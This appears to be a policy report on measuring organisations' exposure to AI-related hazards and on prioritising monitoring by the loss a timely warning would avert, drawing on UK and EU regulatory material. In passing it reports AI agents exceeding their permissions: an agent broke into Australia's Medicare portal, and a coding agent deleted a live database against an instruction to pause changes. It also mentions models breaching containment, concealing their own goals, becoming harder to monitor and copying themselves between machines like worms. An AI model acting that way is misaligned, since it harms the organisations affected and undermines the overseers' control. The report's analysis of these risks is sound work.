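The Bank and the FCA published a new survey in October 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), other companies supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that mattered most to their business.

A firm can report only the systems it knows about. If a bank's payroll company adds a language model to software the bank already uses, the bank's staff may notice a new button or nothing at all. The payroll company may rent the model from a developer, which rents computers from a cloud company. The bank has a contract with only the payroll company, but a failure at any of the three could delay its staff's wages.

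Recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed how widely a cloud failure can spread. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank concluded financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. To follow that advice, a bank has to know which providers its suppliers use, because two payroll companies that run on the same cloud give it little protection if that cloud fails.

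### Old systems that become targets

A new model can also expose an organisation that has changed nothing and uses no AI. For example, a list of machines with known flaws would have left out those with the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw until a model found it. A list of the software on each machine would have been much more useful, because the owners could have looked up every copy of OpenBSD on the day they heard about the flaw.

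When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the company may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). By July the Bank was more cautious, saying it was unclear whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026). Which side benefits more at a particular firm probably depends on how much old software the firm runs and how quickly it can fix flaws.

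The same thing can happen without a software flaw. A bank that identifies callers by their voices becomes exposed once anyone can copy a voice from a short recording, even if its telephone system works as designed.

### Permissions that change from day to day

An agent's permissions determine which files it can read, which programs it can run and whether it can reach the internet. Changing a single setting can alter these permissions. For example, an assistant that drafts payments on Monday can send them on Tuesday if an employee ticks a box, and an inventory made on Monday would then be out of date.

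The Bank and FCA survey gives a snapshot of these permissions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the survey's detailed findings come from the 105 of 196 respondents that completed it in full. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Lewis Silkin adds that only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, which would be about two firms. That is reassuring about those firms when they answered, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the sector or about next year. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has said that having a human involved in all of an agent's actions is "unlikely to be realistic".

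An organisation can also be exposed through permissions that someone else has granted to an AI agent. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The agency that runs the portal had not deployed that agent and could not have listed it in any inventory. Contact with outside agents may become routine. In July 2026 the Mills Review of AI in retail finance said that some firms may let customers' agents deal directly with their systems. CIO Dive quotes its conclusion that the terms of access for outside systems will therefore matter more.

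Few governments are well prepared for this. The World Internet Conference found that relatively stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions, securing AI supply chains and sharing near misses each existed in fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed.

### What the available data leave out

Several organisations collect data that bear on exposure, but each covers only part of it.

| Source | What it measures | What it leaves out |
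|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau survey | The share of firms that say they use AI | How much each firm depends on it |
| Financial Stability Board report | How financial authorities monitor AI | The exposure of individual firms |
| Bank of England's November 2026 warning | Threats to the financial system as a whole | Organisations outside finance |
| Developers' usage statistics | Use of a developer's own models | Downloaded copies, and the systems that customers connect |
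| Internet scans | Systems that respond to outside requests | Systems behind firewalls, and agents' permissions |
| Insurers' records | Policyholders' precautions and claims | Uninsured organisations, and losses too small to claim for |

The Census Bureau's survey is the most frequent of these, with results every two weeks. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The Financial Stability Board describes the survey as cheap compared with a purpose-built one, but says that it covers the largest financial institutions unevenly and that many small firms can obscure what the big ones are doing. In a sector of 1,000 firms, for example, the ten biggest banks could all adopt AI and raise the share by only one percentage point.

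The survey asks whether a firm uses AI to produce goods or services and whether it plans to in the next six months. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements and one that uses AI to approve loans could both answer yes, while a firm whose main supplier depends entirely on AI could truthfully answer no.

Financial regulators can ask more detailed questions, but few do so often. Fewer than half of the authorities that answered the Financial Stability Board's survey collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more frequently. Most of their data collection was voluntary, and the firms least willing to answer may have the most to hide. Few authorities tried to measure how critical each AI service was, and those that did mostly relied on the firms' own judgement. Some have made progress since 2025, but the two latest Bank and FCA surveys were still two years apart. In 2024, the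 kind of models behind chatbots accounted for 17% of the AI uses that firms reported. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The firms surveyed and the questions changed, so the difference isn't a precise measure of growth, but a regulator working from the 2024 answers would have had a poor picture of AI use in 2026.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that more sophisticated agents and open-weight models are making cyber and operational risks more prominent, and that shared technologies and providers are connecting financial firms more deeply. This is a useful warning about how trouble could spread, but a small bank's manager would still have to find out whether the bank's own suppliers were among those providers.

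Developers know more about how people use their models, but a software company that builds a model into its product may look like a single customer, even if a thousand clinics use the product. The developer also can't necessarily tell whether the model's answers go to someone writing a report or to a program that changes patients' records.

Insurers have a financial reason to find out how exposed their customers are. They can ask about security before selling a policy and investigate after a claim. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the FCA recommends firms consider cyber insurance, so insurers' records may come to cover more of the sector. But a form completed in January won't cover an AI agent that the firm connects to its accounts in March, and claims arrive only after a loss.

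### Estimating what two scans both missed

An internet scan can find copies of a program without a questionnaire, by sending requests to millions of internet addresses and recording which ones respond in a way that is typical of that program. But researchers have to know how the program responds before they can search for it, so the scan usually comes after people have started using it. For example, researchers scanned for exposed copies of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers, in early 2026, when people were already running it.

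No scan finds everything, but two independent scans can give an estimate of how much they missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. For scans, the formula is:

estimated total = systems in first scan × systems in second scan ÷ systems in both

Suppose one company finds 20,000 exposed agents, another finds 15,000, and 10,000 appear in both lists. The second company found half of the first company's systems (10,000 ÷ 20,000). If it also found half of all exposed systems, its 15,000 are half of the total, which must be about 30,000:

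20,000 × 15,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30,000

Together the two lists contain 25,000 different systems (20,000 + 15,000 − 10,000), so about 5,000 exposed agents are on neither list.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. But both companies will probably find the same easy targets and miss the same difficult ones. Suppose another 10,000 agents use an unusual setting that neither scanner can detect. Both scans would give the same results, so the estimate would still be 30,000 when the true total is 40,000. A third scan with the same blind spot would not help, but one that uses a different method might, and so might asking a random sample of organisations to check their own machines.

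Other errors make the estimate too high. If some systems change internet addresses between the scans, the companies may not recognise them. If they matched only 7,500 of the 10,000, the estimate would rise to 40,000. The estimate will also be too high if owners remove some agents and others install new ones between the scans, which is likely when a program is spreading quickly.

Even an exact count of agents would not show what each one can access. An agent that can read one person's shopping list counts the same as one that can log in to a hospital's network.

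### Four rough measures of exposure

The Financial Stability Board lists proxies that authorities can use when direct indicators are unavailable, including the number of AI patents that banks apply for. Among the largest American banks, AI's share of patent applications rose for years and then levelled off over the three years before the report, while adoption of generative AI grew rapidly. Patents are therefore a poor guide to how much a bank relies on AI it buys from others.

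Four other measures are closer to what a defender needs to know.

**Shared suppliers.** In the 2026 Bank and FCA survey, the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of AI models for 54%. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, points out that many firms could lose a service at once if an attacker broke into a shared provider or the provider shut the service down as a precaution. But sharing a supplier doesn't always make harm more likely. A large provider may have better security than its customers, and a single repair protects all of them. The number of firms that share a supplier is therefore a better guide to how far a failure would spread than to how likely it is.

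An organisation can count the agents able to read or change confidential records, send money or reach the internet. This is more informative than asking how autonomous they are, because an agent that only makes recommendations may still have access to all patient files, which an attacker could trick it into revealing.

The average time to install security fixes can hide the most dangerous delays. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 computers and fixes 950 of them within three days, but the other 50 take 60 days. The median is at most three days. If attackers need 14 days to exploit a new flaw, those 50 computers will still be vulnerable, and one may be enough to let the attackers in. The group should therefore record how long its slowest important systems take. It also needs to know why they are slow, because the Bank has warned that more frequent updates can themselves disrupt services. For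 example, rushing out an untested fix could take down a hospital's patient-record system.

Firms may not have a fallback that works. Many firms in the Bank and FCA survey said their cloud services were both critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving a provider. The plans may also be too slow for a sudden failure, since moving to a new provider can take months and a hospital needs its records the same day. The problem may get worse. Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England* reports that an expert panel convened by the Bank expects firms' ability to replace AI providers to grow more slowly than their use of AI.

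An outage can reveal a dependency that nobody had recorded. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volumes and price swings on financial markets changed when ChatGPT went down. This suggests that enough investors were using it to affect the market, although no register listed them. Organisations can find their own unrecorded dependencies more safely by switching off a service for an hour during a planned drill and seeing what stops.

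These measures can give a very different picture from a survey of AI use, as this invented comparison of two hospital systems shows.

| | Chatbot for appointment letters | Pharmacy stock system |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI? | Yes | No |
| Hospitals sharing it | 1 | 9 |
| Access by agents | Appointment times only | None |
| Time to install fixes | 2 days | 45 days |
| Fallback | Staff write the letters | None tested |

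An adoption survey of an organisation with a chatbot and an old pharmacy system would record only the chatbot. If a new model became much better at finding flaws in old software, the pharmacy system would be in far more danger.

### Mapping dependencies before a jump

A dependency map records the software an organisation relies on, the suppliers behind that software and what staff would do if any of these failed. The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities keep registers of critical AI services, and Mondaq advises financial firms to map their exposure through suppliers as well as through their own AI use. Organisations can record only some of this information before a capability jump.

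Software, suppliers and fallbacks usually change slowly enough for a map to stay useful for months. A map can't list undiscovered flaws, but once somebody finds one, it can show within minutes who runs the affected program. Permissions change too fast to track with a yearly form, so an organisation would have to collect them automatically from the systems that grant them. This may not be possible for tools that staff have installed without telling anyone.

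The amount of work required is a serious objection. The Financial Stability Board reports that collecting these data takes a lot of work for both firms and authorities, and that authorities often need follow-up discussions to understand the answers. But nobody has to map everything. Suppose the hospital group uses 600 software products and needs two days of staff time to trace the suppliers behind each one. A full map would take 1,200 working days. If only 30 of the products are essential for keeping patients safe during the first two days of an emergency, mapping those would take 60 days.

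Regulators could save effort in a similar way. Detailed work with the top ten respondents to the Bank and FCA survey would cover 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, though only 43% of all reported systems. It would miss small firms, but many of those rely entirely on suppliers, so a regulator could learn about hundreds of them by questioning a few suppliers. Shorter surveys also help. One authority told the Financial Stability Board that it got a very high response rate because its questions were simple.

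AI may also reduce the work of mapping a firm's systems. Liz Oakes said in a speech published by the Bank of England that AI tools can help firms do this and find dependencies they would otherwise miss. But such a tool may need access to much of the network, and an attacker who took control of the tool or stole the finished map would know which systems to target next.

One objection to a national register of who runs which software is that it would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Firms also have legitimate reasons to keep their suppliers and business methods secret, and a search for unapproved AI tools can easily turn into surveillance of employees.

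One answer is to leave the detailed maps with their owners, so that there is no central list to steal. When a dangerous flaw appears, the authorities announce which software it affects, and each organisation checks its own map. But nobody can then see when hundreds of organisations depend on the same small company. Firms could deal with that by giving the regulator only the names of the suppliers behind their most critical services, without passwords, network plans or details of individual staff. This list would still need good protection, but it would be much less useful to an attacker than the full maps.

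Regulators may find it harder to get answers from suppliers, which often fall outside financial regulation. Britain has a scheme for overseeing critical third parties to the financial system, but in April 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the finance ministry would not commit to bringing major AI and cloud companies into it before the end of the year. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the scheme's powers were "sitting unused".

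Mapping also has a limit that more money or stronger powers would not remove. Australia's Medicare agency could have mapped its own systems and suppliers perfectly without finding any sign of OpenAI's agent. But it could have known that the portal accepted requests from anyone on the internet and that non-public files were behind it.

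## Ranking by what a warning would change

A hospital group that has mapped its software and suppliers knows what a hazard could affect, but its security staff still have to decide what to check this week. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, suggests checking wherever a check would prevent the most harm. That may not be the largest risk as ranked by likelihood and severity.

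Information is useful only if it could change what someone does. If the group will replace an old server next week anyway, a warning that criminals can break into it makes almost no difference. The same is true of a warning about a danger that nobody can reduce. Both risks may be large, but watching them closely would waste staff time.

### Sorting by urgency and consequences

The closest published scheme, in the World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, uses a situation's urgency and potential consequences to choose among four responses. A situation is more urgent if harm is already frequent, can spread quickly or leaves little time to intervene. The consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

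| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly limited in each incident | Rapid response | Share reports between platforms, warn people at risk |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Long-term monitoring | Track effects on different groups, adjust training or teaching |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Test for dangerous abilities, restrict or delay use, keep a way to shut the system down |
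| Lower | Limited and easy to correct | Routine management | Human review, user feedback, periodic checks |

Scams that imitate a manager's voice would probably call for a rapid response. The report's education example fits long-term monitoring, because a school would learn little from weekly checks. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. They did better in practice, but after losing access they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had not used AI.

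The grid is more useful than a plain severity rating because it shows what to do next. But the report sets no numerical thresholds and describes its judgements as qualitative, so two analysts could put the same hazard in different rows. A team with 20 hours a week also can't use the grid to decide how to split that time between two urgent hazards.

Urgency also rises as the time to intervene gets shorter. This is reasonable while there is still time to respond, but after that, checking more often achieves nothing. The report partly allows for this by recommending safeguards before deployment for the worst urgent situations. However, someone who used the grid to schedule monitoring could still spend the most hours on hazards where monitoring would do no good.

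### How much loss a warning averts

A formula can separate the size of a risk from the benefit of watching it:

loss averted = probability × loss × share avertable × chance of noticing in time

Expected harm is probability times loss. The avertable share is the fraction of the loss that a timely response would prevent, beyond what the organisation would have prevented without a warning. The chance of noticing in time depends on the usable warning time (lead time minus response time) and on how often someone checks.

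Suppose a team checks every *T* weeks and always recognises the signal, which is equally likely to appear at any time between checks. Then:

chance of noticing in time = usable warning ÷ *T*

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. If the team has four weeks of usable warning and checks every 13 weeks, it succeeds only if a check falls within the four weeks after the signal appears. The chance of that is 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%.

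Here are three invented hazards for the hospital group, with expected losses in thousands of pounds a year and times in weeks.

| Hazard | Expected loss | Share avertable | Lead time | Response time | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Criminals get an open-weight model that can break into the old records system | 200 | 30% | 52 | 13 | 39 |
| B. A new kind of voice scam reaches the finance office | 100 | 50% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
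| C. Attackers exploit a newly announced software flaw | 150 | 60% | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The group checks each hazard every 13 weeks and can afford to check one of them weekly.

| Hazard | Loss averted with checks every 13 weeks | Loss averted with weekly checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 15.4 | 50 | 34.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weekly checks should go to B, although it has the smallest expected loss. The group already has plenty of time to respond to A. For C, even a signal noticed on the first day would come two weeks too late.

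C needs a faster response. If staff could disconnect the affected systems within half a week instead of waiting three weeks for a tested repair, and disconnecting them prevented as much of the loss as the repair would, weekly checks would avert 45. The group should therefore fund a way to disconnect systems quickly before it funds more checks.

A capability jump can reverse the ranking. Suppose a new technique cuts A's lead time from 52 weeks to 15, leaving two weeks of usable warning. Checks every 13 weeks would now avert only 9.2, while weekly checks would still avert 60. Switching to weekly checks would therefore avert 50.8 more, which moves A to the top. The jump would probably also make A more likely, but the calculation doesn't depend on that. A register that scores only likelihood and severity might not show the change at all.

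Some hazards need an earlier signal because a response would work much less well once the harm had begun. The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* describes a warning from Anthropic that small AI models may be months away from behaving like computer worms, which copy themselves from device to device. Such a worm would have no central off switch. A team that waited for the first worm to spread could prevent little of the loss, so it would do better to watch for a small model that copies itself between machines in a test.

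Before estimating that a warning would avert none of the harm, the team should ask whether someone else could act on it. Passing on a warning is often the quickest response. OpenAI could not repair Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but the agency that ran it took the portal offline the day it confirmed the flaw.

### How often to check

Weekly checks on B are unnecessary if the team always recognises the signal. A check every four weeks would always fall within the four weeks of usable warning, so it would avert the full 50. Moving from checks every 13 weeks to every four would raise the number from four a year to 13, and each of the nine extra checks would be worth about £3,800. The further 39 checks a year needed for weekly monitoring would add no value.

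But teams miss signals, and another check gives them a second chance. Suppose each check has an independent 80% chance of recognising the signal for B.

| Time between checks | Checks within the usable warning | Chance of noticing in time | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 | 80% | 40 |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 96% | 48 |
| 1 week | 4 | 99.8% | 49.9 |

Moving from four-weekly to two-weekly checks averts another 8, but moving to weekly checks averts only 1.9 more. Even that figure may be too high, because the checks may not be independent. An analyst who misses a new scam because it is spreading in a language she doesn't read will probably miss it again next week, so a different source would help her more than checking the same one again.

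One check can also cover several hazards. Tests of how quickly models turn software flaws into attacks are relevant to both A and C, so the group should add up the gains for both before deciding whether the tests are worth their cost.

### When to act on an alarm

So far, every alarm has been real. To decide how likely a danger must be before it acts, an organisation has to compare the cost of a needless response with the benefit of a necessary one. Suppose acting costs £5,000 and, if the danger is real, averts £50,000 of loss after that cost has been paid. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, acting is worthwhile when:

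*p* × 50 > (1 − *p*) × 5

This gives a threshold of 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%. Spending the £5,000 only if the danger were more likely than not would set the threshold far too high.

Most alarms can be false even when the signal is fairly accurate. Imagine a signal that detects 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where there is none. If the danger is real in 1% of cases, then in 1,000 checks:

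- the danger is real 10 times, and the signal detects 8 of these
- there is no danger 990 times, and the signal gives about 50 false alarms

About 14% of the alarms are real (8 of roughly 58). That is above the 9% threshold, so the group should act on every alarm even though about six in seven are false. The eight necessary responses save £400,000 and the needless ones cost about £248,000, which leaves the group roughly £152,000 better off.

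The threshold for acting rises with the cost of the response. If acting cost £20,000 for the same net benefit, the threshold would be 20 ÷ 70, or 29%, and a single alarm at 14% would not justify it. The same alarm can therefore justify warning a hospital's finance staff but not delaying the release of a new model, which would cost its developer far more. But the delay might also prevent harm to thousands of other organisations, so a calculation that counted only the developer's own losses would set the threshold too high.

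When an alarm falls just short of the threshold, the team can run a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, a second alarm raises the probability from 14% to about 72%. If the second test takes a week, the team still has three weeks to spare for B, but for C the harm has begun by the time the result arrives.

### Alarm fatigue

These calculations unrealistically assume that people respond to the fiftieth alarm as carefully as to the first. When most alarms from hospital bedside monitors turn out to be false, for example, staff start to answer them slowly or silence them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

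Fatigue can make a less sensitive signal the better choice. A stricter version of the signal above detects only 50% of real dangers but halves the false-alarm rate to 2.5%. The table compares the two signals over 1,000 checks, using the original costs.

| Signal | Alarms | Net saving if staff act on all of them | Net saving if staff ignore 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | About 58 | £152,000 | £107,000 |
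| Strict | About 30 | £126,000 | £88,000 |

The sensitive signal is better if staff treat both signals the same way. But if it raises so many alarms that staff ignore 30% of them, while still acting on every alarm from the strict signal, the strict signal saves £19,000 more.

Adding alarms without removing any will eventually make the important ones easier to miss. The team can check whether this is happening by recording how many alarms people act on and how quickly. It can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that a weak alarm starts a ten-minute check and only a confirmed one wakes the head of IT.

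### Owners and review dates

Someone has to be responsible for each estimate and for acting on it. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must allocate four responsibilities, listed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

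A hospital group could do this more simply by giving each hazard one named owner and having a colleague from another department check the owner's estimates. The owner needs the authority to start the response, because waiting for permission counts as response time. If the owner of the voice-scam hazard had to wait up to four weeks for a committee to meet, the response could take six weeks instead of two, leaving no usable warning.

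Each entry also needs a review date, after which nobody should rely on its estimates. At the review, the owner checks whether the lead time has changed and measures the response time in a drill instead of copying last year's figure. The drill may reveal that a team needs longer than the half a week it expected to disconnect a system, for example because the only person with the password is on holiday.

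### Events that force a new ranking

Scheduled reviews alone are too slow for capability jumps. After the jump in the example, A has two weeks of usable warning. If the jump comes at a random point between reviews 13 weeks apart, the next review has an 85% chance (11 ÷ 13) of coming too late. The team therefore needs a list of events that reopen an entry immediately.

| Event | Estimate it is most likely to change | Question for the owner |
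|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a new model or tool | Lead time | Can attackers already do something we expected next year? |
| A safeguard fails | Share avertable | Would our planned response still work? |
| A near miss occurs | Probability | Could it happen here, with a worse result? |
| AI takes on a more important job | Loss | What would now stop if it failed? |

Companies release models so often that reopening every entry after each release would cause alarm fatigue. Each entry's owner should instead write a narrower condition for reopening it in advance, such as "an open-weight model takes over a practice network from start to finish".

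A safeguard that fails at one organisation may also fail at others. The World Internet Conference describes an AI agent on a coding platform that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform then separated its development databases from its live ones. Any firm that relied on an instruction to hold back its own agents had reason to reopen its entry for this risk immediately.

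Near misses are harder to interpret. At an industry summit in Dublin in October 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called the year's incidents "early warning shots" from systems that were not yet very powerful, according to The Straits Times. He expected that worse ones could follow in the next couple of years without more work on security. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, considers two explanations for the attack on Hugging Face. It describes the immediate lesson as one about neglected basic security, but raises the graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

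These explanations would change different estimates. If poor security was the only problem, ordinary precautions should still prevent most of the loss. If agents can learn to plan around safeguards, a smaller share of the loss can be averted for every hazard that involves them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring. It published its findings ten weeks after the attack, so an owner who waited for them before reopening an entry would have waited longer than B's lead time.

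A trigger also works only if someone tells its owner about the event. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission of their incidents before making them public. A hospital is unlikely to get such early notice, but it could ask for it in its supplier contracts. Otherwise, it has to follow public warnings from its national cyber security agency.

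### When to stop watching closely

Without a rule for removing hazards, a short list grows until the team can't follow it. The clearest reason to remove a hazard is that the organisation has dealt with it. Once the hospital group has replaced its old records system, a warning about attacks on that system would not change what the group does.

The group can also check a hazard less often if it judges at two reviews in a row that closer monitoring is no longer worth the effort. The World Internet Conference similarly says that better safeguards may allow some risks to return to routine management. The owner should record why the hazard was moved and which event would return it to closer monitoring.

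A year without an incident is a poor reason to drop a rare hazard, since most years will pass without one anyway. For a hazard like C, where every warning comes too late, the group should keep the hazard on its list but stop paying for frequent checks, and give the money and a deadline to whoever can speed up the response.

### The EU's qualified alert

The European Union's AI Act lets a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts issue unscheduled warnings about AI models. The panel sends these "qualified alerts" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for a model with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties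 for its developer. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, without waiting for a request. At least a simple majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 people if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to open an investigation, take other measures or close the alert. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.

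Those two weeks are only part of the response time. The panel has to write the alert and vote on it first, and the AI Office's next step may be to request documents or test the model, neither of which protects anyone immediately. If a hazard gives six weeks of warning, the AI Office could use a third of that time deciding whether to act. The alert is better suited to hazards that give several months of warning.

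The vote should reduce false alarms, but it could also delay good warnings. If members approved an alert only when they thought the danger was more likely than not, their threshold would be 50%, even though the costs might justify asking questions at 9% or less. The law requires only a reason to suspect a risk, so members can vote for an alert without being convinced that harm will follow.

There is no public sign that the panel has used this power. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so no one could send alerts for the first ten of those 12 months.

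By the time the panel was working, the European Commission had other ways to get information. It issued its first formal requests to AI developers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and can test a model itself if the answers are inadequate. It also held a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

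The panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. These cover every case in which a model breached containment, whether each one affected the EU, and what the companies have changed (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, 25 November). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its accounts of the panel's work mention no qualified alert, but it can withhold confidential material, so an unpublished one is possible.

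The Commission already knew about the incidents and was asking questions, so an alert would probably have changed little, and the lack of one doesn't mean that the panel failed. An alert would be more useful if a member saw a danger that the Commission had missed or was slow to investigate. No public case has yet tested whether the panel's 31 experts could agree on an alert in time.

### What if the inputs are guesses?

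The main objection to ranking by loss averted is that nobody knows the inputs. Ziosi and colleagues say that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage advanced AI risks because the technology is changing so quickly. Multiplying four guesses can produce a figure such as 34.6 that looks far more reliable than it is.

We can test this by changing the guesses and seeing which conclusions hold.

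| Conclusion | When it holds |
|---|---|
| A gains nothing from weekly checks | Its lead time is at least 26 weeks |
| B gains from weekly checks | Its lead time is between 2 and 15 weeks |
| C gains nothing from weekly checks | Its lead time is 3 weeks or less |

These conditions don't depend on the probability, the loss or the share avertable, as long as each is nonzero. Even if those estimates were all wrong by a factor of ten, B would still be the only one of the three risks to benefit from weekly checks. The same is true if the lead times are wrong, within the limits in the table. For example, A's could be half the original estimate.

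Mistakes about timing matter much more near those limits. If C's lead time were four weeks instead of one, weekly checks would avert 83 more than checks every 13 weeks, and C would move from the bottom of the list to the top. The group can do little to make its lead times more certain, because measured delays between a new ability and harm range from days to years. A drill would measure the group's own response times, and is probably a better use of a day than further debate about whether C's probability is 4% or 6%.

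The ranking after the jump is less reliable. Weekly checks then gain 50.8 for A, 34.6 for B and, if the group can respond to C in half a week, 41.5 for C. A modest change in any of the expected losses would reverse the order, so the group should treat the three as equal and start with whichever takes the least effort to check.

The decision to act on an alarm is also sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the cost of acting and the net benefit could each be half or double the original estimates, the threshold for acting could be anywhere from 2% to 29%. The example's 14% falls in the middle of that range, so the group should look for a cheaper first response or a quick second test before it commits to the full cost.

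Another objection is that the method could lead organisations to neglect disasters that nobody has a good response to, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over an AI system. This is a danger if people round a small avertable share down to zero. Suppose a disaster has an expected loss of 10,000 and a timely warning would avert 1% of it. The warning would still avert 100, twice the most that any warning could avert for B.
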